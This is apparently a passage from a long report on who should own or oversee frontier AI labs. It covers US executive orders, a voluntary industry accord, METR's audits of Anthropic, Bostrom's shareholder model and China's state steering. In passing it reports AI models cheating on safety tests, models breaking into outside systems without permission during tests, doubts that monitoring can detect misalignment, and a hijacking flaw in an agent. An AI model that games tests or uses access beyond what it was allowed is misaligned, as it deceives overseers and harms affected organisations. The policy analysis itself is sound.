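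Thierer also expects cronyism, with firms competing to please politicians and politicians using the government's shares for other purposes. The Trump administration has already used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Bearer-Friend and Polcz share this worry about private deals, so they want a statute, conflict-of-interest rules and an independent commission modelled on the Federal Reserve. That would be an improvement, but the president would still nominate the commissioners, and Trump's dismissal of a nuclear safety commissioner in 2025 suggests that formal independence may not protect them.

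His concern about speech is more serious for AI than it would be for steel, because people increasingly get information from AI models. A government with a seat on a lab's board could press the lab to change how its models describe the government. Thierer points to the head of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Somin similarly warns Sanders's supporters that they would be giving Trump and his successors influence over the labs. Advocates of public ownership can point out that a few private owners already control how the models answer. But users who dislike one company's choices can now switch to another, which wouldn't help if the government owned half of every company.

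As an alternative, Thierer proposes broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. This seems a better way to share the wealth than taking shares, because a cash tax raises money without giving politicians votes in a company. The proposal is less convincing as an answer to the military and safety arguments, because a tax can't stop a training run and rules take time to write. Thierer's case also depends on real competition between labs. If an intelligence explosion left one company far ahead, a takeover would have no competitive market to destroy.

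Public ownership would also make safety rules more expensive for the government that writes them. If a safety order took 5% off the value of the $1 trillion lab, a government with a 5% stake would lose $2.5 billion, too little to matter to the US Treasury. If the whole industry lost 5% of its value under Sanders's plan, the fund would lose $350 billion, as much as it was due to pay the public that year.

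## The case for private labs under government oversight

One argument for leaving AI labs with private investors is that a government that owns no shares in them loses no dividends when it orders one to stop. Companies would build the models, and the government would inspect them, buy the ones it needs and, if necessary, ban the ones that are too dangerous.

Advocates want the builder and the inspector to be separate. In a national project, the officials who certify a model as safe work for the same president as the officials who want to use it. A regulator that oversees three labs can also compare them. If two labs report that their models cheat on safety tests and the third reports nothing, the regulator can investigate the third first. Since the arrangement already exists in some form, nobody has to negotiate a treaty or find $1 trillion to buy a company. The government could still choose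 something stricter later, but it would have trouble separating labs it had already merged.

Government oversight is difficult because the companies know more about the technology than the state does and pay several times a civil servant's salary. They can also train a new model before an agency finishes writing a rule about the previous one.

### The comparison with defence contractors

A state could supervise private AI labs much as the United States supervises defence contractors, with resident inspectors, cleared staff and a veto over foreign customers. Private shareholders own Lockheed Martin, but Pentagon staff inspect each aircraft before the government accepts it, and government auditors check the costs. The company needs a licence to sell a weapon abroad. If a foreign firm buys a contractor that does secret work, the Pentagon can require that American citizens it has approved run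 that work.

Most of the Pentagon's control comes from its money, though. Lockheed earns nearly three-quarters of its revenue from the US government and almost all the rest from foreign governments, whose purchases Washington has to approve. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. By early 2026 that was less than 1% of the company's annual revenue, and a lab can afford to lose a customer of that size.

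The products differ too. The Pentagon specifies what a fighter aircraft must do and then tests whether it does. A frontier lab often discovers what a model can do only after training it, and it sells the same model to many customers. So a state that wants the kind of control over AI labs that it has over defense contractors has to influence who else gets the model, which a purchase contract alone doesn't let it do.

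The defence industry also shows the danger of losing competition. By the Pentagon's count, the 51 large aerospace and defence contractors of the early 1990s had merged into five by 2022. A government with so few suppliers can't easily punish one of them for poor work, and AI has only three leading American labs to begin with.

### Soft nationalisation

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke described how the US government might gain this kind of control over companies that don't depend on its money. They observed that private American labs led the field and would probably be among the first to build transformative AI. Such AI would affect the balance of military power, and the US government has treated technological superiority as a top priority for decades. They therefore expected the government to take more control as each new security worry arose, a process they called soft nationalisation.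 They listed 13 sets of policy levers, each ranging from ordinary regulation to something close to ownership. The table groups them and adds what is publicly known to have happened by early December 2026.

| Levers | Mild form | Strong form | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and management | Regular reports | The government appoints executives | Voluntary early access to some models |
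| Joint work | Single contracts | Labs merge into a federal agency | Contracts and the Genesis Mission |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban above some threshold | No federal limit on training |
| Customers and uses | Lists of major customers | The government distributes the models | Officials vetted the first users of GPT-5.6 |
| Compute | A register of chips | The government allocates all large clusters | Export controls on chips |
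| Staff and security | Cybersecurity standards | The government employs the researchers | No general clearance requirement |
| Money | Special taxes | The government buys the company | No stake in a frontier lab |

Cheng and Katzke expected the government to combine levers, choosing a package strong enough for the threat but still legal and politically possible. In the mildest of their three hypothetical scenarios, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions. The US government responds by restricting where key researchers may work and travel, posting officials inside the labs, and paying researchers through joint projects. In the second, set in late 2029, China develops swarms of autonomous drones, and the US government requires labs to do military work, demands security clearances, puts its own directors on their boards,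 and introduces permits for advanced chips.

The government buys a company outright only in the last example, set in 2035, in which a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular people. This is an unusually easy case for full nationalisation because the startup is small and the government mostly wants to stop its work rather than improve it.

They considered seizing the leading labs a last resort because officials would worry about losing the competition between companies that had put America ahead. Seizure would also be very expensive. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, their AI research was tied up with the rest of their business, and a complete takeover might have to include Nvidia, then worth $3 trillion. Above all, a government that could vet customers, place inspectors in the labs and block exports would already have most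 of what it wanted.

The term "soft nationalisation" is too broad if it covers contracts and reporting rules, because banks, airlines and drug companies would then all be partly nationalised. It is more useful for cases in which the state takes over a decision that owners normally make, such as when to release a product.

By that stricter test, Cheng and Katzke were right about the direction. The government acted on particular companies for national security reasons and didn't take ownership of them. They were less accurate about the pace and the cause. They imagined strong intervention around 2029 in response to foreign threats, but it came in June 2026 in response to an American company's own model. They also expected control to keep increasing. In June the government went from a voluntary scheme to forcing a model off the market within ten days, but by September it was asking the companies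 to police themselves. Officials had mostly used requests and an old export law, which they could stop using as quickly as they had started.

### The June order and the testers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks after postponing the signing of a similar one, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He had worried that the earlier order could weaken America's technological lead. Both the May draft and the final text ruled out an "FDA for AI", an idea some officials had discussed and named after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final text also cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

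Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark for AI's hacking abilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does and the developer agrees, the government gets early access to the model before any other "trusted partners" do, and helps choose those partners. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

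Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the order's 30-day wait can delay public release by more than a month. Suppose a lab finishes a covered model on 1 March and shares it with the government that day. Selected banks and software companies could get it on 31 March, and if they need a month with it, the public has to wait until the end of April. The order covers only release, so the lab can use the model for its own research throughout, even though an intelligence explosion would probably start during such internal use. The benchmark for coverage also measures only hacking, so the order wouldn't cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

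Many experts liked the order when it appeared. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues) collects reactions from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In it, Kit Conklin argues that voluntary tests let the government study the most dangerous models without slowing the industry as a licence would. Tess deBlanc-Knowles adds that developers would no longer have to invent a release process on their own, as Anthropic did for Mythos. Raul Brens Jr. is less sure that 30 days is enough, since the US government took about two months just to organise its response to Mythos.

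Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) led the government's work on testing models for national security risks. CAISI is an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It can't demand access to a model or block its release, so it depends on voluntary agreements like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024.

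This cooperation has produced results. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the AI itself could have taken control of the computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But OpenAI had strong reasons to want them fixed, and the case is weak evidence of what would happen if CAISI found a problem that took six months to fix.

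The June order gives the director of the NSA the decision on hacking ability and mentions CAISI's parent institute only among the bodies to consult. The NSA knows far more about breaking into computers than CAISI does, but its tests are secret, so outsiders can't examine them. DeBlanc-Knowles also expects companies to be confused about which agency to work with.

### The Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers more dangers than the order but has no legal force. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

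It commits each company to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) during training and after deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
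3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Large banks use a similar structure. It is a sensible way to stop bad news from getting lost inside a company, and earlier incidents had made the need for it obvious. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them.

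But the layers mostly test whether a company's controls work as the company intended. They don't set a level of risk at which the company has to stop, and the reports go to the company's own board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the agreement allows for laws later. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as all that was needed.

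### The Super Intelligence Force and self-regulation

In early October the White House launched the Super Intelligence Force to put the Accord into practice. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow the companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. An industry runs and pays for such a body, but the body makes rules for its members and punishes those that break them.

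The best American example of an industry body under government oversight is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine stockbrokers or expel them from the business. Brokerage firms fund it, and federal law requires nearly all firms that deal with the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton chaired from 2017 to 2020, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI body could match FINRA's expertise and speed fairly easily, but it couldn't make membership compulsory without a new law, so a lab that disliked a ruling could resign.

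The nuclear industry offers a closer model for what AI companies could do by themselves. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers to inspect each plant and gives it a confidential grade. A poor grade embarrasses executives in front of their peers and can raise the plant's insurance premiums. The utilities took this seriously because another accident anywhere could have closed all of their reactors.

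Even so, the institute's peer pressure sometimes needed the government's backing. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a severe letter, and the company's top executives left.

AI labs share some of the utilities' motive, since a disaster at one lab could bring harsh rules for all. But the utilities were mostly local monopolies that lost nothing by sharing safety lessons, while the labs compete for the same customers. Labs that agree to delay their products may also break antitrust law, and nobody has tested whether the Defense Production Act's defence for voluntary agreements would cover a pause in AI development.

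### Would the companies police themselves well enough?

The main reason for doubt is that a company bears only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing the world $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If it could remove the danger with a delay that costs it $20 billion, its shareholders would do better if it released the model at once, although the world would gain $80 billion from the delay. An honest audit wouldn't change this, because releasing the model would still be better for shareholders even if the board knew the risk was exactly 1%.

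Some binding law exists at the state level. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents, and send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, one millionth of the value of a $1 trillion lab. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have proven insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how labs use their models internally.

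The best evidence on what outside auditors can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, and found that the company's February report didn't adequately support that conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long and, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, covered automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment.

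In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. They thought this was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

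These are useful findings, and Anthropic didn't redact any of them, although it had the right to veto the whole review. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence but not whether the evidence was complete. If the company had missed an incident or left one out, they would have had no independent way to find it. Their agreement also won't hold for long, because it depends on the models remaining too weak to cause a catastrophe.

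On 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). In the first results, published three weeks later, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

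Better access made the evidence harder to publish. Anthropic can still remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry for safety as well as profits. The public therefore has METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning. An inspector with a security clearance could show the same evidence to officials with the power to act on it.

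Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few people, its staff have close social ties to the labs, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last point is the most important, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors and they can order it to change, while METR can't order a lab to do anything. Even the supervisors' powers aren't always enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023. But Gyges goes too far in denying that METR is a meaningful check at all, since METR told the public in its reviews that Anthropic's safety case was weaker than the company's conclusion suggested.

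### Has the government created a licence without a law?

Other critics think the government already has too much control over the labs. OpenAI accepted the government's limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, but it objected that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because companies now know what might happen to them if they decline. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

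A normal licence restricts the government as well as the company. The Food and Drug Administration publishes the evidence it requires and explains its refusals, and a drug company can challenge them in court. The AI companies have few of these protections. By its own terms, the June order creates no enforceable rights. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but had still not published it in mid-October. At that point, outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether a participating company could still share its models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

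The secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses the Democrats. Such an administration might also approve a model from a company in which the president's family has invested while holding back a competitor's. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders have no way to find out under the present system. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that an administration able to block a lab's revenue could demand concessions, including over what its models may output.

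Courts offer only limited protection. Just Security argued that judges would immediately stop a permit system that had no basis in statute. That is probably right, but in June the government used an existing export law, and OpenAI agreed to a request, which a judge can't strike down once the company has accepted it.

Defenders can reply that the system was fast because it was informal. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch 12 days after its limited release, while the standard target for reviewing a new drug is ten months. A formal licensing scheme would need an act of Congress and then detailed rules, which agencies often take more than a year to write. The secret benchmark may be worth keeping even if Congress acts. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes it as the foundation for any mandatory system, which would have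 to measure when a model had become dangerous.

Twelve days is quick. Speed is a strong reason to let the government act before all the rules are ready, but a much weaker reason to keep the rules secret once they exist. The NSA could publish the deadlines, the grounds for delaying a release and the names of the partners with early access while still protecting its test questions.

### What Congress could add

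Several critics accept that the government should be able to block a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects to the arbitrary way the government did so in June, but agrees with Anthropic that the government needs the power to stop unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant a temporary power of this kind, with compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. It describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts.

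Anthropic drafted its own version, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, complained that the draft also made blocking a model extremely hard for the executive branch. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but defended its overall record, including its support for SB 53.

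A high bar for blocking models would protect companies from a vindictive president but also hinder a careful one. A time limit could address both problems by letting the government stop a release immediately on its own judgement, for perhaps 30 days, then requiring it to persuade a court with access to the classified evidence before extending the ban. To cover an intelligence explosion, this power would have to apply to a lab's internal use of a model as well as its release.

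## The case for private labs owned by shareholders worldwide

A regulator can stop a private lab from releasing a model, but the lab's owners still collect the profits and elect the directors. Bostrom, a philosopher best known for the book *Superintelligence*, would let almost anyone become an owner, including Chinese citizens and the Chinese government. He calls this open global investment. He thought the labs of mid-2025 already came fairly close to it, so he argues against nationalising them as much as he proposes changing them.

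### AGI Corp

In the fullest version, one American company, "AGI Corp", is listed on a stock exchange. Private investors, pension funds and foreign states buy its shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country, and ideally charities buy much of the rest. The US government helps the company get ahead by subsidizing it, restricting its competitors' access to chips, and waiving antitrust law so that it can buy those competitors. In the other version, several companies compete and the government does none of this. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

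The host government regulates the company and can block a product or halt development until the company meets a safety standard. He doubts that written rules could keep up with an intelligence explosion, so officials might have to meet the executives regularly or work inside the company. Either the company or the government could stop a dangerous product, whereas in a national project only the government could.

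In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Several measures would make the promise harder to break. The company could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries, as oil and mining firms do in unstable countries, and keep some data centres and model weights abroad. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys that the American data centres need to keep running. For example, nine countries could each use their key to send a regular signed message, and the centres would run only while at least four messages arrived. Shutting them down would then require at least six countries to stop sending messages.

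These protections have drawbacks that the paper mostly leaves out. They may make it harder for Washington to stop the company as well as to seize it, because an American order to halt a dangerous model might not reach a copy in another country. Each extra site also gives thieves another place to try to steal the model.

### Why rely on property law?

A treaty organisation would need new rules, and nobody would know how well they worked until the stakes were enormous. Company law, by contrast, is old, courts enforce it every day, and many powerful people depend on it. Bostrom expects these people to defend AGI Corp because they would own part of it and because a government that confiscated it might confiscate their other property next. He compares this to the way multinationals bring in prominent local families as co-investors before building something expensive in a country with weak courts.

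An AI company would need political allies more than a defence contractor does. Contractors protect themselves partly by putting factories in politically important districts, but an AI company employs few people relative to its value and may be blamed for destroying other people's jobs.

The argument is fairly convincing for American shareholders but much less so for investors from a rival country, whom the model most needs to reassure. Foreigners' property rights tend to be weakest just when their governments are in conflict with the host country. During the First World War, the United States seized the American business of the German company Bayer, and auctioned it in December 1918. In 2024, Congress told TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app's American operations or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

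### Would a rival with shares race less?

Bostrom claims only that shares might make a rival's project somewhat smaller or less urgent. He thinks they could be the deciding factor if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

The condition for racing from the discussion of international projects shows why the effect is small. An outsider races if the expected value of racing, *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*, is greater than *S*, the value of staying out. Now give it shares that will be worth *D* if the American company wins and nothing otherwise. It collects *D* if it stays out, but it also collects *D* if it races and loses. The condition becomes

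*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* > *S* + *pD*.

If the rival's chance of winning (*p*) is one in ten and its shares would be worth $1 trillion, they discourage racing by only $100 billion. If the same amount were paid only on condition of not racing, as in MacAskill's plan, it would discourage racing by the full $1 trillion. Bostrom suggests a similar condition for votes, reserving the shares with the most votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Extending the condition to profits would probably do more to slow a race, though it would make the shares less like ordinary property.

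### The inequality comparison

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to dispute the common assumption that a government project would be fairer than a company. The coefficient measures inequality, and it is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

To calculate it, line up the world's people from those with the smallest stake to those with the largest, and plot the share of the total that each fraction of them holds. If *B* is the area under the curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2*B*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people. If they own a national project equally and nobody else owns any of it, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area is a thin triangle:

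*B* = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

*G* = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958, or about 0.96.

For open investment, he uses the distribution of shares in general. Global wealth has a Gini coefficient of about 0.89, and shares are more concentrated than wealth, so he puts the coefficient for share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. It would be the same if 8 to 10% of the world's people owned all the shares equally, so the company would in effect have about twice as many owners as the national project.

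The gap is small, and the second figure is a guess. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares. If the same were true worldwide, the next 9% of people owned the rest equally, and everyone else owned nothing, the Gini coefficient would be 0.94. Including inequality within each group would make it higher still. The two arrangements might then be similarly unequal.

The calculation also leaves out taxes. Bostrom expects them to favour his model, because many governments would tax their residents' dividends and spend the money on people who own no shares. But he admits that the company's taxes would go mainly to the host country, which is a reason for other countries to prefer a joint project like Intelsat. Americans who own no shares would also do worse than under a national project, in which each of them would have an equal stake. Because they can vote, this may matter more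 politically than a difference of a few hundredths in the Gini coefficient.

The most important omission is control. A person who owns a share through an index fund gets some of the profit but usually leaves the voting to the fund manager. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, but citizens can vote a representative out, while a saver can only move the money, and in many workplace pensions can't easily do even that. (He is right that equal influence for every American over a national project is optimistic too.)

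### How a few owners can outvote everyone else

Bostrom's illustration has three classes of share. All receive the same profit, but class A carries one vote per share, class B ten and class C a thousand. Anyone in the world could buy class A, while founders and other key parties might get class C. Suppose AGI Corp has a million shares:

| Class | Shares | Share of profits | Votes | Share of votes |
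|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 90% | 900,000 | 23% |
| B | 98,000 | 9.8% | 980,000 | 25% |
| C | 2,000 | 0.2% | 2,000,000 | 52% |

A few founders could control a lab even if its ownership were spread widely. If 900,000 people in a hundred countries each held one class A share and four founders each held 500 class C shares, the founders together could win every ordinary vote while receiving 0.2% of the profits. A foreign government that bought class A shares up to the 20% limit would have about 5% of the votes.

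Bostrom says that his numbers are only an example and that votes should ideally be widely spread too. But he also wants to let founders keep control, because otherwise they may refuse to list their companies. These two aims are hard to reconcile, and so far founders have been the ones who decide.

### Objections and replies

Open investment would make founders and early investors extraordinarily rich, which is hard to accept for critics who believe these people endangered everyone by starting the race. Bostrom replies that they followed the rules of the time, and that societies should be slow to confiscate wealth retroactively. Governments could still add a higher tax bracket, for example an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion. A tax starting that high would not resolve the complaint, since the threshold is far above what founders and early investors hold. Nobody at Anthropic, for example,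 has a stake close to that large. A lower threshold would be compatible with his model as long as the rate stayed well short of confiscation.

People with no savings can't buy shares. Bostrom agrees that this is unfair but asks what the realistic alternative would give them, and suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf. MacAskill's project would give India a little under 1% of the equity in return for not racing. Buying the same stake in an AI company valued at $2 trillion would cost India nearly $20 billion. Poorer countries would find even a modest stake much harder to afford.

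Bostrom also considers whether such differences would matter if AI brought astronomical wealth. Someone who owned a thousand galaxies could give everyone alive ten solar systems by giving away 0.1% of them. He doesn't rely on this argument, partly because people care about their rank as well as their comfort, and partly because few governments would find it reassuring beforehand.

The host country could let foreigners buy shares in a lab but deny them access to its AI. Bostrom concedes that rival countries might build their own AI for this reason, even if they trusted the United States to respect their shares. He replies that a national project or a closely held company would give them even more reason to do so, because they wouldn't get dividends either. That is true, but the dividends may not do much to dissuade them. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to cut foreigners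 off from Anthropic's Fable, and a country worried about its army or power grid needs the model more than a share of the revenue.

Other critics think that nobody should be building superintelligence yet and that selling shares in it makes a reckless race look like normal business. Bostrom answers that he is comparing ways to develop AGI, not asking whether to develop it, and that his model would be the wrong one for someone who wants a complete stop. He also thinks researchers are more likely to align AI than governments are to shut it down. But wide ownership could make a shutdown less likely because, as with government stakes, a safety order would cost the owners money. The investors who are supposed to defend the company against confiscation, including pension funds in many countries, would then also have a reason to fight a halt.

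### Who owns the leading labs

When Bostrom wrote in June 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all privately held, and most people could invest in them only indirectly. By early December 2026, anyone with access to the American stock market could invest in four of the five labs below.

| Lab | Can the public buy shares? | Who controls most of the votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | Its seven founders |
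| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| xAI | Yes, through SpaceX | Elon Musk |
| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg |
| OpenAI | Not yet | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |

SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI, raised a record $75 billion in its IPO in June (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Days earlier, analysts and major institutional investors had expressed alarm about its corporate governance (Grice, 2026, *‘Novel and extreme’*). Anthropic then broke the record by raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Its shares, sold at $83, opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

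At $83 a share, $81.3 billion is about 980 million shares, or 5 to 6% of the company. Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of those shares for individual investors, who therefore got at most about 1% of the company (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). More Americans will probably acquire a little over time through index funds and retirement plans (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).

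Anthropic separates profits from votes even more sharply than the AGI Corp example does. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock. The public buys class A, which can never have more than 49.9% of the votes. The founders jointly hold a single class F share, which has the other 50.1% and receives no profits. Amazon and Google hold class N, which shares in the profits but normally has no votes. A trust elects most of the board. Each founder also owns about 240 million class A shares, worth some $27 billion at the opening price, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

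Bostrom hoped that charities would own part of the company, and Anthropic did something similar by putting about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. However, the fund is Anthropic's own and its shares are non-voting. Investors were evidently willing to buy on these terms. Unequal voting has also become common elsewhere. According to Lichtenberg, 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

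Anthropic's new shareholders have bought into a company with a strong reason to speed up AI development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic has made AI that improves AI the core of its business plan, and is telling investors it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June. Wehner (2026) reported that month, in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, that the company hadn't settled the timing. By September Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Bostrom had anticipated some of the reasons an AI company might hesitate to go public. For instance, a listed company has to reveal more to competitors, and it might have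 to justify to analysts giving up billions in profit because its models could be conscious.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after interest in a larger round fell short. The foundation that controls OpenAI held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A listing would let more people own part of OpenAI without necessarily giving them control.

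The labs' protection from governments is less developed than their share ownership. As far as is publicly known, the US government has not promised any of these labs that it won't nationalise them or force their foreign shareholders to sell. A foreign government seeking a large stake would face an American security review, which can block the purchase or limit its voting rights. A Chinese state fund therefore probably could not buy a fifth of Anthropic today, and even if it did, the founders could still outvote it with their single share.

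## China's private firms under state direction

The Chinese government has power over DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI lab, even though the state owns only a small part of the company and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls nearly all of it. Some DeepSeek engineers need official permission to travel abroad, and officials have screened prospective investors. The Cairo Review calls this way of governing "state steering" and argues that the term fits China better than "nationalisation".

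### The main tools

China regulates AI mostly through administrative measures, which ministries can issue in months. It has planned a general AI law since 2023 but had not enacted one by October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures of July 2023 (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued with six other government bodies. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator (Xie and Zhao, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). Two weeks before the rules took effect, one large app store removed nearly 100 apps connected to ChatGPT because they lacked Chinese licences.

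The assessment is largely about content, which has to be consistent with "core socialist values". Under technical requirements from 2024, the company must test its model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it isn't supposed to answer. A national standard formalised the security requirements in 2025, and *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the benchmark companies must now meet in practice. Companies had filed 346 services by 31 March 2025, including DeepSeek's, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

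After a service launches, inspectors can ask where its training data came from and how its algorithm works, and the authorities can suspend it if it breaks the rules. But Article 2 exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A lab could therefore use a new model in its own research for months without filing anything. The American executive order of June 2026 has the same gap.

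Cybersecurity reviews can do more damage. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, regulators opened a review and ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange the following year and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion, though the government never took ownership of the company.

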